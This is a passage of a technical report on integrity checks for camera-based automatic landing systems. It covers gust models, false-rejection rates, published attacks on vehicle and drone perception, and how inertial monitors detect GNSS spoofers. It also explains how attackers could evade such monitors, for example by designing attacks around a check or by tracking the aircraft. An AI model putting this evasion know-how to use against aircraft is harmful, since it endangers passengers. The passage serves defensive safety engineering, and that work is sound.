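Engineers often simulate gusts with the Dryden model, which treats turbulence as random noise with a given strength and a typical size. The US military specification MIL-F-8785C (1980) contains a version for heights below 1,000 feet. With the height *h* in feet and *W*₂₀ for the wind speed 20 feet above the ground, its formulas are

*σ*_w = 0.1 *W*₂₀

*σ*_u = *σ*_v = *σ*_w / (0.177 + 0.000823 *h*)^0.4

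*L*_w = *h*

*L*_u = *L*_v = *h* / (0.177 + 0.000823 *h*)^1.2.

Each *σ* is the standard deviation of gust speed along the flight path (u), sideways (v) or vertically (w). Each *L* is a scale length in feet, roughly the distance over which gusts stay similar. According to *Aerospace Blockset*, the documentation of a simulation package, *W*₂₀ is typically 15 knots for light turbulence, 30 for moderate and 45 for severe.

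A simulator produces the gusts one small time step after another. Yeager (1998), in *Implementation and Testing of Turbulence Models for the F18-HARV Simulation*, gives this rule for the gust along the flight path:

*u* ← (1 − *V* Δ*t* / *L*_u) *u* + *σ*_u √(2 *V* Δ*t* / *L*_u) *η*,

where *V* is the airspeed and *η* is a new random number with a standard deviation of 1. In moderate turbulence at 500 feet, with steps of a hundredth of a second, the example aircraft's gust keeps 99.8 per cent of its last value and gains a random change of about 0.13 m/s.

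Yeager also gives the rate at which the air itself rotates around the aircraft, for a wingspan *b*:

- roll: 1.9 *σ*_w / √(*L*_w *b*)
- pitch: *σ*_w √(π / (2 *L*_w *b*))
- yaw: *σ*_w √(2π / (3 *L*_w *b*))

The table applies these formulas to an airliner with a 34 m wingspan at 500 feet. For the vertical acceleration, it assumes that a 1 m/s gust changes the lift by about 4 per cent of the aircraft's weight, which is reasonable for an airliner at 70 m/s.

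| Standard deviation at 500 feet | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical gust | 0.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Horizontal gust | 1.0 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Vertical acceleration of the aircraft | 0.3 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Rotation of the air, roll | 1.2°/s | 2.3°/s | 3.5°/s |
| Rotation of the air, pitch | 0.8°/s | 1.5°/s | 2.3°/s |
| Rotation of the air, yaw | 0.9°/s | 1.8°/s | 2.7°/s |

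The accelerations in the table are somewhat too high, because the aircraft soon starts to move with the gust. The rotation rates are only a rough guide to how fast the aircraft turns, because its inertia resists quick changes but its tail swings the nose towards a sideways gust. In moderate turbulence, a typical sideways gust changes the airflow's direction by 1.6 degrees. If the nose followed that change within a second or so, it would turn at about the rate in the table.

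Rotation gets faster near the ground, where vertical gusts are smaller in size. At 200 feet, all three rotation rates are nearly 60 per cent higher than at 500 feet. They are also about 75 per cent higher for a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan, such as the Cessna that carried Daedalean's camera.

The Dryden model has some weaknesses that matter for a plausibility check. Moorhouse and Heffley, in *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence*, write that large gusts are more frequent in reality than in a Gaussian model. Real turbulence is patchy, and pilots notice that simulated turbulence is too symmetrical, with each disturbance soon followed by its correction. The von Kármán model puts relatively more energy into rapid gusts than the Dryden model does. Moorhouse and Heffley consider this difference unimportant unless the relevant motion is at least about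 ten times faster than the model's main gust frequency. For vertical gusts at 500 feet, that frequency is about 0.07 cycles a second, while six frames a second can show motion of up to 3 cycles a second. A frame-to-frame check therefore works partly in the range where the Dryden model underestimates the gusts.

The Dryden model also describes an average of all conditions in clear air. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)* lists terrain roughness and wind shear, a change of wind over a short distance, among the factors the model omits. The military specification adds shear separately, as a 90 degree change in wind direction over a certain height. Moorhouse and Heffley trace this part of the specification to the winds during a real accident, which gave the crew no obvious sign of danger. If a 12 m/s headwind became a crosswind while the example aircraft descended 100 m, the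 pilot would have to turn the nose by about 10 degrees over 27 seconds, or only 0.4 degrees a second. Because the turn continues in one direction, a test that adds up small innovations could flag it as a persistent vision error.

Regulators already require wind models in tests of automatic landing. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires manufacturers to demonstrate landing performance under wind, turbulence and wind shear, and across different weights, centres of gravity and flap settings. Its guidance material specifies how to model the wind. In the United States, Boeing developed a more elaborate model that combines a mean wind, shear and random gusts, with strengths that depend on the weather. The FAA published it in 1974 for certifying landing guidance in simulators, and Moorhouse and Heffley include it in their survey. A developer could run a vision check inside the same simulations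 if the simulations also reproduced the camera's errors and timing.

### Checks without inertial data

Gusts barely affect a position test over a single frame. Even if the aircraft moved sideways at the full speed of a typical moderate gust, it would travel 0.3 m between frames, far less than a vision error of 13 m.

The effect is larger after a gap in the camera's output. At 1.9 m/s the aircraft could be 9.5 m off its predicted path after 5 seconds, which raises the combined error from 13 m to 16 m. A 43 m limit that rejects one good frame in a thousand in calm air would then reject about eight in a thousand. The designer could restore the original rate by widening the limit to 53 m. This is an upper estimate of the effect, because an airliner does not pick up the full speed of a sideways gust within a few seconds.

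Rotation causes much more trouble for a test in the image. Consider a filter that expects the runway to stay in the same place between frames, with a combined error of 1 pixel. In still air, a limit of 3.3 pixels would reject one good frame in a thousand. At 1.8 degrees a second of yaw, the runway shifts by 10 pixels between frames, and with yaw rates that vary by this amount the filter would reject about 75 per cent of good frames. Returning to one false rejection in a thousand would require a limit of 34 pixels. At 3 km, that limit corresponds to 51 m, which is more than the width of the runway, compared with 5 m for the calm-air limit.

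A filter can improve on this by assuming the aircraft keeps turning at its latest rate. But according to the formulas Yeager lists, the air's yaw rate changes substantially within about half a second, or three frames. If the aircraft turned exactly as the air does, the best prediction from the previous frame would still be off by about 7 pixels. Measuring the camera's rotation from the background, as Daedalean's tracker does, removes much more of the shift but relies on the images being checked.

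Daedalean's pose filter uses a very simple motion model that treats changes in the aircraft's velocity and rotation rate as random noise averaging zero. Balduzzi and colleagues expected this model to be accurate enough for the intended conditions. A designer could allow for gusts by increasing the noise, but the filter would then follow vision errors more closely too. Gusts and vision errors are hard to tell apart by how long they last. At 500 feet, sideways gusts stay correlated for about 4 seconds, vertical gusts for about 2, and the errors of Daedalean's network for about 3.

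Balduzzi and colleagues tested that filter on simulated approaches, adding smooth sinusoidal movements to represent realistic flying. These slow movements show whether a filter lags behind a manoeuvre, but they do not include the abrupt rotation that gusts cause.

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with an explicit rejection rule. The system guides a simulated Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, down the last 800 m to a runway at Ann Arbor. A Kalman filter tracks the runway's corners in the image. It uses the detected corners as a measurement if they are close to those in the previous frame; otherwise it discards them and uses its own prediction.

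In rough air, this rule could reject a series of good frames. If a gust turned the camera quickly, the correctly detected corners would be far from their previous positions, and the filter would replace them with predicted corners that might not account for the turn. The next good detection could then be even farther from the stored corners. The flight model that Shoouri and colleagues used to design the controller assumes no wind, so it does not cover this case.

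The Airbus and ONERA system has a related weakness in its image search. Kraïem and colleagues explain that the software saves computing time by updating the centre of its search area only every fourth frame, on the assumption that the scene changes little in between. If a camera with the example focal length runs at 30 frames a second and turns at 5 degrees a second, the scene shifts by 23 pixels over four frames. The search area has to be large enough to contain the runway after such a shift.

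### Where camera and IMU disagree

The check can use gyroscope readings to subtract most of the rotation before testing the image. The next table repeats the sideways test at 500 feet, with a limit that rejects 0.1 per cent of good frames in still air. It assumes that the aircraft yaws at the same typical rates as the air and that timing is the only extra source of error.

| Good frames rejected | Light | Moderate | Severe |
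|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for rotation | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| Gyroscopes, timing wrong by 10 ms | 0.17% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Gyroscopes, timing wrong by 1 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Gyroscopes therefore remove nearly all the extra rejections, and accurate timing removes most of the rest. However, average rates understate the rejections in patches of stronger turbulence. If gusts were briefly twice as strong as the moderate value, a system with a 10 ms timing error would reject about 4 per cent of good frames during that patch, and the rejections would tend to come in short runs.

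When the aircraft rotates at 5 degrees a second, a 10 ms timing error shifts the image by 1.7 pixels. That equals 0.05 degrees of attitude, or 2.6 m sideways at 3 km. Calibration can remove a constant delay but not a varying one. Forward motion matters far less, since the aircraft covers only 0.7 m in 10 ms.

**Separation.** An airliner's camera may be many metres from its IMU, and the two move differently when the aircraft rotates. The camera's velocity is

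**v**_camera = **v**_IMU + **ω** × **r**,

where **ω** is the rotation rate and **r** is the position of the camera relative to the IMU. At 5 degrees a second, a camera 20 m ahead of the IMU moves sideways 1.7 m/s faster than the IMU does. If the software ignored this, its prediction would be off by 0.29 m after one frame. That is only 0.2 pixels at 3 km but 1.2 pixels at 500 m, so this error grows more important late in the approach. Correcting it is easy on a rigid aircraft. With the camera's position known to 5 cm, the remaining velocity error is less than half a centimetre a second.

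Gusts bend the fuselage between the camera and the IMU. Bending of 0.05 degrees shifts the image as much as the 10 ms timing error does, even if the clocks are correct. If a 20 m section of fuselage bent like a beam fixed at one end under an even load, its free end would tilt by that angle after moving only 13 mm. A fixed mounting correction cannot remove this error because the bending changes with each gust. Shoouri and colleagues put their camera on the tail and assume a constant transformation between camera and aircraft. That assumption is exact in a simulator with a rigid aircraft, but a real tail moves slightly.

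Engines and airflow vibrate the camera much faster than gusts turn the aircraft. An angular vibration of 0.01 degrees moves the runway in the image by up to 0.35 pixels either way. At six frames a second this looks like random noise, so the designer can add it to the expected vision error. The IMU can correct for vibration only if it shakes with the camera and takes readings quickly enough. At 100 readings a second, it cannot properly record vibration faster than 50 cycles a second.

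Camera rotation during the exposure causes motion blur. Daedalean limited the exposure to 5 ms. At 5 degrees a second, a 5 ms exposure smears a point across 0.9 pixels in the example camera, while a 20 ms exposure would smear it across 3.5. Balduzzi and colleagues note from their second flight that, with a fixed aperture, the short exposure made the images darker than the scene looked to a human eye. Blur also makes it harder to say when the camera took the picture. The centre of the smear corresponds to the middle of the exposure, so timestamping the image at the start of a 5 ms exposure adds an error of 2.5 ms.

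Some cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row instead of all at once. If a sensor takes 20 ms to read 3,000 rows, a runway 3 km long, seen from 3 km away, covers about 58 rows, and the camera records its near and far ends only 0.4 ms apart. At a rotation rate of 5 degrees a second, this distorts the runway by less than 0.1 pixels. Using the first row's time for the whole image causes a larger error. If the runway is halfway down the image, its rows are recorded 10 ms later, which adds another 1.7 pixels. To avoid this, the software can calculate the time for the rows that contain the runway, or the designer can choose a camera that exposes all rows together.

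Putting the camera and a small IMU on the same rigid bracket reduces the separation and flexing between them, along with much of the effect of vibration. The aircraft's main INS can still supply velocity and position. A common trigger or clock for the camera and IMU removes most of the timing error, as in the VISION project.

### Thresholds that widen with rotation

Several of these errors are proportional to the rotation rate, so a fixed threshold is either too tight in gusts or too loose in calm air. The software can instead calculate a new limit for each frame from the gyroscope readings. For the sideways test, the limit is

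3.29 × √(*σ*₀² + (*f* *ω* *σ*_t)²),

where *σ*₀ is the normal spread of the innovation in pixels, *f* is the focal length, *ω* is the measured rotation rate in radians a second and *σ*_t is the timing uncertainty. With *σ*₀ at 1 pixel and *σ*_t at 10 ms, the limit is 3.3 pixels when the aircraft is not rotating, 3.9 at 1.8 degrees a second and 6.6 at 5 degrees a second. Good frames then fail at the same one-in-a-thousand rate in each case.

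The wider limit lets larger false outputs through. At 3 km, a vision output that is wrong by 7 m sideways has a 92 per cent chance of failing the check when the aircraft is not rotating, but a 17 per cent chance when it is rotating at 5 degrees a second. A false output that the check would normally reject could therefore enter the filter during a gust.

This opening is usually brief. In moderate turbulence the yaw rate keeps changing direction and is below 0.9 degrees a second for about 40 per cent of the time. A false output that lasts several seconds will therefore be checked against a nearly normal limit in many of its frames, which can catch it unless the filter's estimate has already moved towards it. To keep the filter from following false outputs, the designer should add the extra uncertainty to *R*, the covariance of the camera's errors, instead of only widening the limit. The filter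 then gives less weight to each output it accepts while the aircraft is turning quickly. At 5 degrees a second, the variance of the innovation is about four times its normal value, so the weight drops to roughly a quarter of normal.

The rotation rate used to set the rejection limit must come from gyroscopes. If the software measured it from the images, a false scene or altered image data that appeared to rotate could widen the limit that should reject it.

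Filters that learn the noise level from recent innovations have the same problem. Kraïem and colleagues made their filter adaptive because the noise in real vision measurements changes over time and includes many outliers. But if a filter attributes every run of large innovations to increased camera noise, a persistent false output can raise the threshold for rejecting it. An upper bound on the noise estimate limits this increase, although the noise in genuinely bad conditions may exceed the bound and cause false rejections.

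A system can also ignore the camera whenever the aircraft turns faster than a set rate. At the typical rates for 500 feet, the yaw rate would exceed 5 degrees a second about 0.5 per cent of the time in moderate turbulence and 6 per cent in severe turbulence. An INS can easily coast through such short gaps. Ignoring the camera is safer than accepting doubtful outputs, but it works only with inertial data, because a camera-only filter would lose its measurements just when its prediction was least reliable.

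Reducing the timing uncertainty is better than either method. With an uncertainty of 1 ms instead of 10 ms, the limit at 5 degrees per second is still 3.3 pixels, so there is little widening to manage.

### How often does this happen in flight?

It is unclear whether anyone has published a measured false-rejection rate for a runway vision system in turbulence. The rates given here are calculated from a gust model and assumed camera errors, and could be wrong by a large factor for a particular aircraft.

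The false-rejection rate matters because a system may interrupt only a limited number of approaches. Thys and colleagues assume that weather prevents the camera from producing any measurement on 5 in 100 approaches, and they allow false alarms on a further 3. If another 5 in 100 approaches were turbulent, and half of those had a false alarm, turbulence alone would account for 2.5 of the 3 allowed false alarms. A rate averaged over mostly calm flights would not reveal this problem before the system entered service in a windy place.

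If 0.5 per cent of good frames failed in moderate turbulence, a developer would need about 20,000 good frames to record 100 rejections and estimate the false-rejection rate to within about 10 per cent. That is 42 approaches like the example if rejections are independent, and probably more than a hundred if they come in runs of three. The developer would also need accurately timestamped camera images and inertial data, and an independent measurement of the aircraft's position, to confirm that the rejected frames were good.

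## How often have checks over time caught attacks in tests?

In tests on road vehicles and drones, checks that compare successive frames have caught anything from 1 per cent of attacks to nearly all of them. They did best when a false object appeared suddenly, and worst when the attack shifted a real object slightly or kept the false motion smooth. None of the landing studies described so far ran a temporal check against an attack, though other studies may have.

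### Tests on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a runway detector, all of which check each image separately. One is the approach-cone check. Another rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) or amount of edges is more extreme than in almost all the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. They mention methods that look for objects appearing and vanishing between frames, but did not test them.

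The detector made a mistake on 20 per cent of the 2,212 unaltered test images. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of those images. They also rejected 39 per cent of the images the detector handled correctly, which is 31 per cent of the whole set. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

Their results also show that a detection rate can be misleading without a false-alarm rate. On images with medium blur, the image-property monitor caught every mistake, but only because it rejected every image. It rejected 20 per cent of images with a light frosted-glass effect and missed four fifths of the mistakes on them.

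Blur and fog are not attacks, however. Dario and colleagues intend the monitor of the network's internal values to catch mistakes on images that look normal, and they name attacks as one cause of such mistakes, but they did not test the monitor against any attack. On unaltered images, the monitor caught a fifth of the network's mistakes and rejected 8 per cent of the images the network handled correctly.

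In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) attacked 2,221 synthetic and 103 real runway images from LARD. They used seven published algorithms that make small changes to an image's pixels, which corresponds to a feed attack. As a defence, they trained the network on altered images alongside the originals. With this training, the average error in the six pose numbers was 21.4 per cent on altered synthetic images and 19.5 per cent on clean ones. For real images, it was 29.0 per cent on altered images and 26.3 per cent on clean ones.

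The network had trained on the same kinds of attack used in the test, so these results do not show how it would perform against a new one. Li and colleagues also attacked and scored each image separately. On a real approach, the remaining errors might jump from frame to frame, which a temporal check could detect, or might drift smoothly.

Other tests of landing systems are only indirectly relevant. Shoouri and colleagues used a program to search for conditions in which their simulated aircraft breaks its landing requirements. This can expose weaknesses, but the tests don't involve anyone trying to deceive the camera. According to Bougacha and colleagues, Kouvaros and colleagues applied formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof about software, to a network that locates features for estimating an aircraft's pose. The guarantees apply to the network, not to a check on its outputs over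 time.

### Sudden changes on the road

Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, and the early work is now mainly of historical interest. AdvIT (2019) identified altered video frames because they were inconsistent with neighbouring frames. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, ran an object detector on each frame and on a simplified copy of it, because altered images tend to give different results when simplified. Their method raises an alarm only if the difference persists over several frames, since a tracker would ignore a shorter disturbance. They report an accuracy gain of about 18 per cent over an existing method that judges single frames. Their method uses time to suppress isolated alarms, not to test whether the detected motion is possible.

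*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tests a motion check called 3D-TC2 for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A network uses the previous 20 frames to predict which areas around the car should now contain vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. If the object detector reports a car where the network predicted mostly empty road, the check flags it.

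You and colleagues inserted a false object 5 to 8 m ahead of the car in each of 362 frames, taken from ten recorded drives. The check flagged 98 per cent of the false cars that had fooled the object detector. For false pedestrians, the figure was 57 per cent when the check was paired with one detector and 47 per cent with another. You and colleagues blame the prediction network, which is much worse at recognizing pedestrians than cars. They do not give a separate false-alarm rate, but in the car tests a combined score for recognizing false and genuine objects was about 92 per cent, which suggests the check was less reliable on the genuine ones.

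You et al. assumed an attacker who knew exactly how the check worked but could alter only one frame, after 20 clean ones. The false object therefore had no history and was easy to flag. You et al. left attacks over successive frames to future work, although another team had already shown that an attacker could follow a moving car and keep sending it false LiDAR points. They also expected the check to fail if an object stayed consistently hidden as the car approached.

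PercepGuard (Man and colleagues, 2023) works out what an object is from how its bounding box moves and changes shape in camera footage, then compares the result with the detector's label. If an object labelled as a pedestrian moves like a car, PercepGuard flags it. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that PercepGuard caught 99.0 per cent of attacks in its original tests, with 5.0 per cent false alarms.

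*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, reports weaker results for PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, while the competing defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. If those two shares were equal, PercepGuard missed about 22 per cent of the attacks.

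A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would be far too high for a landing system. If a check with this rate tested 26 new 3-second sequences during the example approach, and false alarms were independent, 74 per cent of normal approaches would have at least one false alarm. Even if only 5 per cent of whole approaches had a false alarm, and one approach in 10,000 was under attack, crews would see about 500 false alarms for every attack the check caught.

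Several later checks also look for consistency over time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites ADoPT (2023) for LiDAR and PhyScout (2024) for sensor spoofing more generally. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a language model that checks seven frames for contradictions. In one of its case studies, the first three frames are clean and a stop sign turns into a speed-limit sign in the fourth. Individual cases like this show that the idea can work but do not give a detection rate.

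*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied cars that share LiDAR data, where one compromised car can corrupt what the others perceive. Its method, PRBI, compares the objects detected in successive frames by dividing the number of matching objects by the number of distinct objects across both frames. If each frame contains ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82.

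The similarity was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. The gap was so large partly because the attacks in the main experiments were designed to disrupt detections as much as possible, without trying to keep successive frames alike. In tests with five cars, PRBI identified every malicious car, on average within two to four frames, and wrongly flagged 0 to 6 per cent of the honest ones. PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct.

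### Small or smooth changes

PercepGuard did much worse against an attack that did not change the object's label, flagging 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack, described in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), used objects placed near a parked car to slightly distort the bounding box that a passing self-driving car calculated for it. The box's position typically shifted by no more than 1 m, but this led the passing car to predict that the parked one would pull out in front of it.

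This does not mean that the attack outwitted PercepGuard. The parked car still looked like a car to the detector, and PercepGuard is designed to catch wrong labels. A rule suited to the attack did better, because the car's apparent heading sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. Lou and colleagues calculated the largest change of heading that a car can make between frames:

*v* Δ*t* tan *θ* / *L*,

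where *v* is its speed, Δ*t* is the time between frames, *θ* is the largest steering angle and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. The rule flags a scene if at least two frames exceed this limit. It flagged 178 of the 400 scenes, or 44.5 per cent.

With the values Lou and colleagues chose, a car at 10 m/s could turn up to 36 degrees in a tenth of a second without breaking the rule, so the rule catches only very abrupt changes. When the software replaced the flagged positions and headings with predicted ones, the share of scenes in which it wrongly predicted a collision fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Both detection rates come from attacked scenes only, so they do not measure how often either check would flag normal driving.

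Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard against an attack they had designed to look consistent over time. The target was a camera drone that follows a person from up to 20 m away. The drone maintains its distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size in the image. The attack shrinks the box, so the drone moves closer. PercepGuard caught 2.8 per cent of these attacks.

The attack was most effective when the attacker had full details of the tracking network, but it also worked without them on three commercial drones. Earlier attacks on trackers were not designed to stay consistent, and Xie and colleagues write that existing checks can detect those. The drop from 99.0 to 2.8 per cent therefore shows that a high detection rate may not hold once an attacker designs around the check, although the tests also used different targets and kinds of deception, which may explain part of the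 difference.

A fixed pattern can produce smooth false motion. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, digitally added such a pattern to vehicles in recorded driving scenes. As the viewing angle changed, the detector placed the vehicle increasingly far from its true position. The error grew steadily over three frames in 70.8 per cent of sequences on average, with mean values of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. A real car can move like that, so motion limits alone would not reject it. The false motion made the simulated driving software brake hard in 55 per cent of cases with one set of prediction and planning programs and in 62 per cent with another.

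The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector. When Ju and colleagues tried the same patterns on other detectors, the error in the final frame was at most 0.13 m. They used only recorded data, three frames at a time, and did not run a temporal check against the attack. The study shows that coherent false motion is possible, but not how often a check would miss it.

The table sets out the measured rates. A dash means that the result has no matching false-alarm rate.

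| Check and test | Attack | Attacks caught | False alarms | Did the attack allow for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2, You and colleagues | False car in one LiDAR frame | 98% | — | The attacker knew the check but could alter only one frame |
| 3D-TC2, You and colleagues | False pedestrian in one LiDAR frame | 47–57% | — | As above |
| PRBI, Yu, Wu and colleagues | Corrupted data from other cars | All malicious cars | 0–6% of honest cars | No |
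| Heading limit, Lou and colleagues | Slightly distorted box around a parked car | 44.5% | — | No |
| PercepGuard, Lou and colleagues | Slightly distorted box around a parked car | 1% | — | No |
| PercepGuard, Xie and colleagues | False distance to a person | 2.8% | 5.0% in the original tests | Yes |

### What carries over to an approach

A runway is easier to check than a car or a pedestrian, because it stays still and its position and width are known. The drone in the tests by Xie and colleagues could not distinguish a box made small by an attack from one that was small because the person was walking away. In 5 seconds of the example approach, the aircraft flies from 1,000 m to 650 m from the runway threshold, and the near end of the runway widens from 90 to 138 pixels in the image. If an attack kept the width at 90 pixels, the measurement would be 48 pixels too small, an error roughly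 a hundred times the typical corner error. PercepGuard's 2.8 per cent therefore does not predict how a runway check that uses the aircraft's measured speed would perform.

Limits on turning are also much tighter for an aircraft. At 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft in the example approach turns by less than 1 degree between frames, compared with the 36 degrees that Lou and colleagues allowed a car in a shorter time. A runway whose heading suddenly reversed would fail a check based on the aircraft's limit.

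3D-TC2 makes its prediction from earlier LiDAR frames, so a false object that lasted long enough would appear in those frames too and could start to look genuine. An inertial prediction avoids this problem unless the filter has already accepted false outputs.

Many road tests start with clean frames, which is a less realistic assumption for a landing. 3D-TC2 had 20 clean frames, the language model had three, and PRBI assumes at least one. In a scene attack, false markings on the ground could already be in view when the camera first detects the runway, so nothing would suddenly appear. The software would then need an accurate starting position from another source to detect the error.

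Distance also makes attacks harder to catch. In tests by You and colleagues, the false objects were within 8 m of the car, but a landing system has to judge a runway several kilometres away. The attack by Lou and colleagues shifted objects by up to 1 m, about a fifth of a car's length. An equivalent shift of a fifth of the runway's width would be 9 m, which is only about 3 pixels at 3 nautical miles and less than the 13 m vision error used in earlier examples. 3D-TC2 caught about half of the false pedestrians and 98 per cent of the false cars, and the pedestrian result may be the better guide to the start of an approach.

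The length of an approach partly makes up for this. Ju and colleagues measured false motion over three frames, but the example approach has 476, and the camera measures the runway more precisely as the aircraft gets closer. Their attack also worked best when the viewing angle changed a lot. On a straight approach, the camera's downward angle to the runway threshold changes little, from 3.2 degrees at 3 nautical miles to 4.8 degrees at 500 m. However, the runway looks 11 times larger at 500 m than at 3 nautical miles, and the tests on cars do not show how a fixed pattern would affect a detector over such a large change in size.

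A direct test would need attacks that last for a whole approach, with matching inertial data, and would have to measure nuisance rejections on normal approaches at the same threshold. If a check caught the attack on all of 299 independent approaches, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. That many approaches would be practical in a simulator. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, so some should be designed to evade the check by people who know how it works.

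## Must a false signal follow the aircraft's real motion?

A false satellite-navigation signal has to match the aircraft's real motion, because the INS measures the effects of every gust and autopilot correction, and a signal that omits the resulting movements soon conflicts with the INS measurements. False footage sent to the landing software in a feed attack should have the same weakness. False markings on the ground avoid this problem because the real camera films them from the moving aircraft. Nearly all the evidence comes from satellite navigation, and applying it to cameras is an inference that still needs testing.

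### How gusts and the autopilot expose a false signal

Satellite spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals that lead a receiver to calculate the wrong position. If the counterfeit signals agree with one another, the receiver cannot find the error by comparing satellites. An inertial navigation system (INS) can still reveal it, because the spoofer cannot change what the gyroscopes and accelerometers measure.

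*An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for aircraft on final approach that relies on movements a spoofer cannot know in advance. GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system.

Suppose a gust in moderate turbulence accelerates the aircraft upwards at 0.6 m/s² for half a second, leaving it 7.5 cm higher than it would have been. A good INS measures that displacement to well within a millimetre, and a receiver that tracks the phase of the satellites' radio waves can measure it to about a centimetre. A counterfeit signal that describes a smooth descent is then 7.5 cm out, and the next gust adds another discrepancy.

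The autopilot also moves the aircraft in response to the false signal. If the false position drifts upwards, the autopilot makes the aircraft descend to get back to the glide path. The reported altitude then looks correct, while the real aircraft sinks below the path by roughly the size of the error. The accelerometers measure the start of that descent immediately, so the false signal has to include it too.

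In earlier studies, the same group found that a spoofer who knew the aircraft's exact path could add an error slowly enough to escape detection. But no aircraft flies its planned path exactly. According to Tanıl and colleagues, even without gusts, the autopilot's reactions made spoofing significantly easier to detect.

### A Boeing 747 on final approach

A spoofer could try to get around the monitor by tracking the aircraft from the ground and copying its movements into the false signal. Tanıl and colleagues calculated how well that would work against a Boeing 747 on final approach. *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft Position*, an earlier version of the analysis by Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, gives the aircraft's speed as 63 m/s on a 3 degree path.

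The monitor uses a cumulative innovation test like the one already described for camera outputs, but it sums all the squared innovations since it started, not just those in a fixed window. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit that good signals would exceed one time in a million. The measure of success is integrity risk, here the probability that the altitude is wrong by more than 10 m and the monitor has given no alarm.

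The analysis makes generous assumptions about the spoofer, who replaces the signals from every satellite and knows the exact error characteristics of the aircraft's INS and receiver. The false error starts small and grows, so that it gradually corrupts the filter's estimates of the inertial sensors' own errors and makes later detection harder. Tanıl and colleagues derived the worst possible pattern of errors over time, which is the one with the largest value of

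(average altitude error)² / (increase in the expected test total).

Making the whole pattern larger increases the top and bottom of this ratio by the same factor, so the ratio depends only on the pattern's shape. A separate search then finds the most dangerous size. A small error rarely reaches 10 m, and a large one nearly always sets off the alarm.

In a 140-second attack by a spoofer with perfect tracking, the most dangerous attack size gave an average altitude error of 9.7 m and an integrity risk of about 6 in a million. The published values imply that the total would be about 2,800 with good signals and would average about 3,500 under attack, compared with an alarm limit of about 3,200. Even this spoofer would therefore usually set off the alarm, and would succeed only when random noise kept the total below the limit.

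With perfect tracking and two satellite measurements a second, attacks shorter than 135 seconds had an integrity risk below 1 in 10 million. Longer attacks let the spoofer add the error more gently, so the risk rose steeply, and in the earlier version it eventually approached 1. Taking measurements less often reduced the risk because it gave the spoofer fewer opportunities to corrupt the filter.

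However, when the spoofer's altitude measurements had random errors with a standard deviation above 4 mm, the integrity risk stayed below 1 in a billion for every attack length tested, which meets the strictest requirement in aviation. Tanıl and colleagues consider 4 mm accuracy unrealistic for any combination of laser, radar and camera tracking. They conclude that the monitor detects spoofing unless the spoofer's tracking is nearly perfect and free of delay.

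Such small errors matter because the satellite measurements are precise. In the simulated receiver, random noise in the phase measurement was only 2 mm. Reflected signals added about 1 cm of error, but this changed slowly and would mostly cancel between one measurement and the next. A new random error of 4 mm in every measurement is therefore large by comparison, and the monitor accumulates evidence of it over successive measurements.

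The result depends on a simplified simulation. Tanıl and colleagues averaged the risk over only 20 samples of tracking noise, because more would have taken too much computing. They also left the effect of repeating a cumulative test, whose successive totals are correlated, for later work. The monitor always started before the attack or at the same moment, and they warn that the calculation may be too optimistic if the attack starts first.

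### Tracking an aircraft from the ground

Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan (2022), in *Detecting GNSS spoofing of ADS-B equipped aircraft using INS*, consider an aircraft's ADS-B position reports as a possible source of tracking data for a spoofer. Anyone with inexpensive equipment can receive these reports, but they give altitude in steps of 25 feet (7.6 m), nearly 2,000 times coarser than the 4 mm in the Boeing 747 analysis.

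Tracking error also reveals the spoofer when the false position is otherwise correct. If it adds a random error *σ*_t to innovations that normally have a standard deviation *σ*, then after *N* independent measurements the total of squared innovations rises above its usual value by about

√(*N*/2) × (*σ*_t / *σ*)²

of its own standard deviations. With *σ*_t equal to *σ* and two measurements a second, the rise is 5.5 standard deviations after 30 seconds. With *σ*_t half as large, it is 1.4 after 30 seconds and 2.7 after two minutes. A smaller tracking error therefore takes longer to find, but random error of any size becomes detectable eventually if the attack continues.

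A spoofer could smooth the tracking data to reduce random error, but smoothing introduces a delay. Tanıl and colleagues note that this delay would make the false signal inconsistent with the INS, mostly during rapid movements. The effect may be small for a large aircraft because it maneuvers slowly.

### What happens with simpler sensors?

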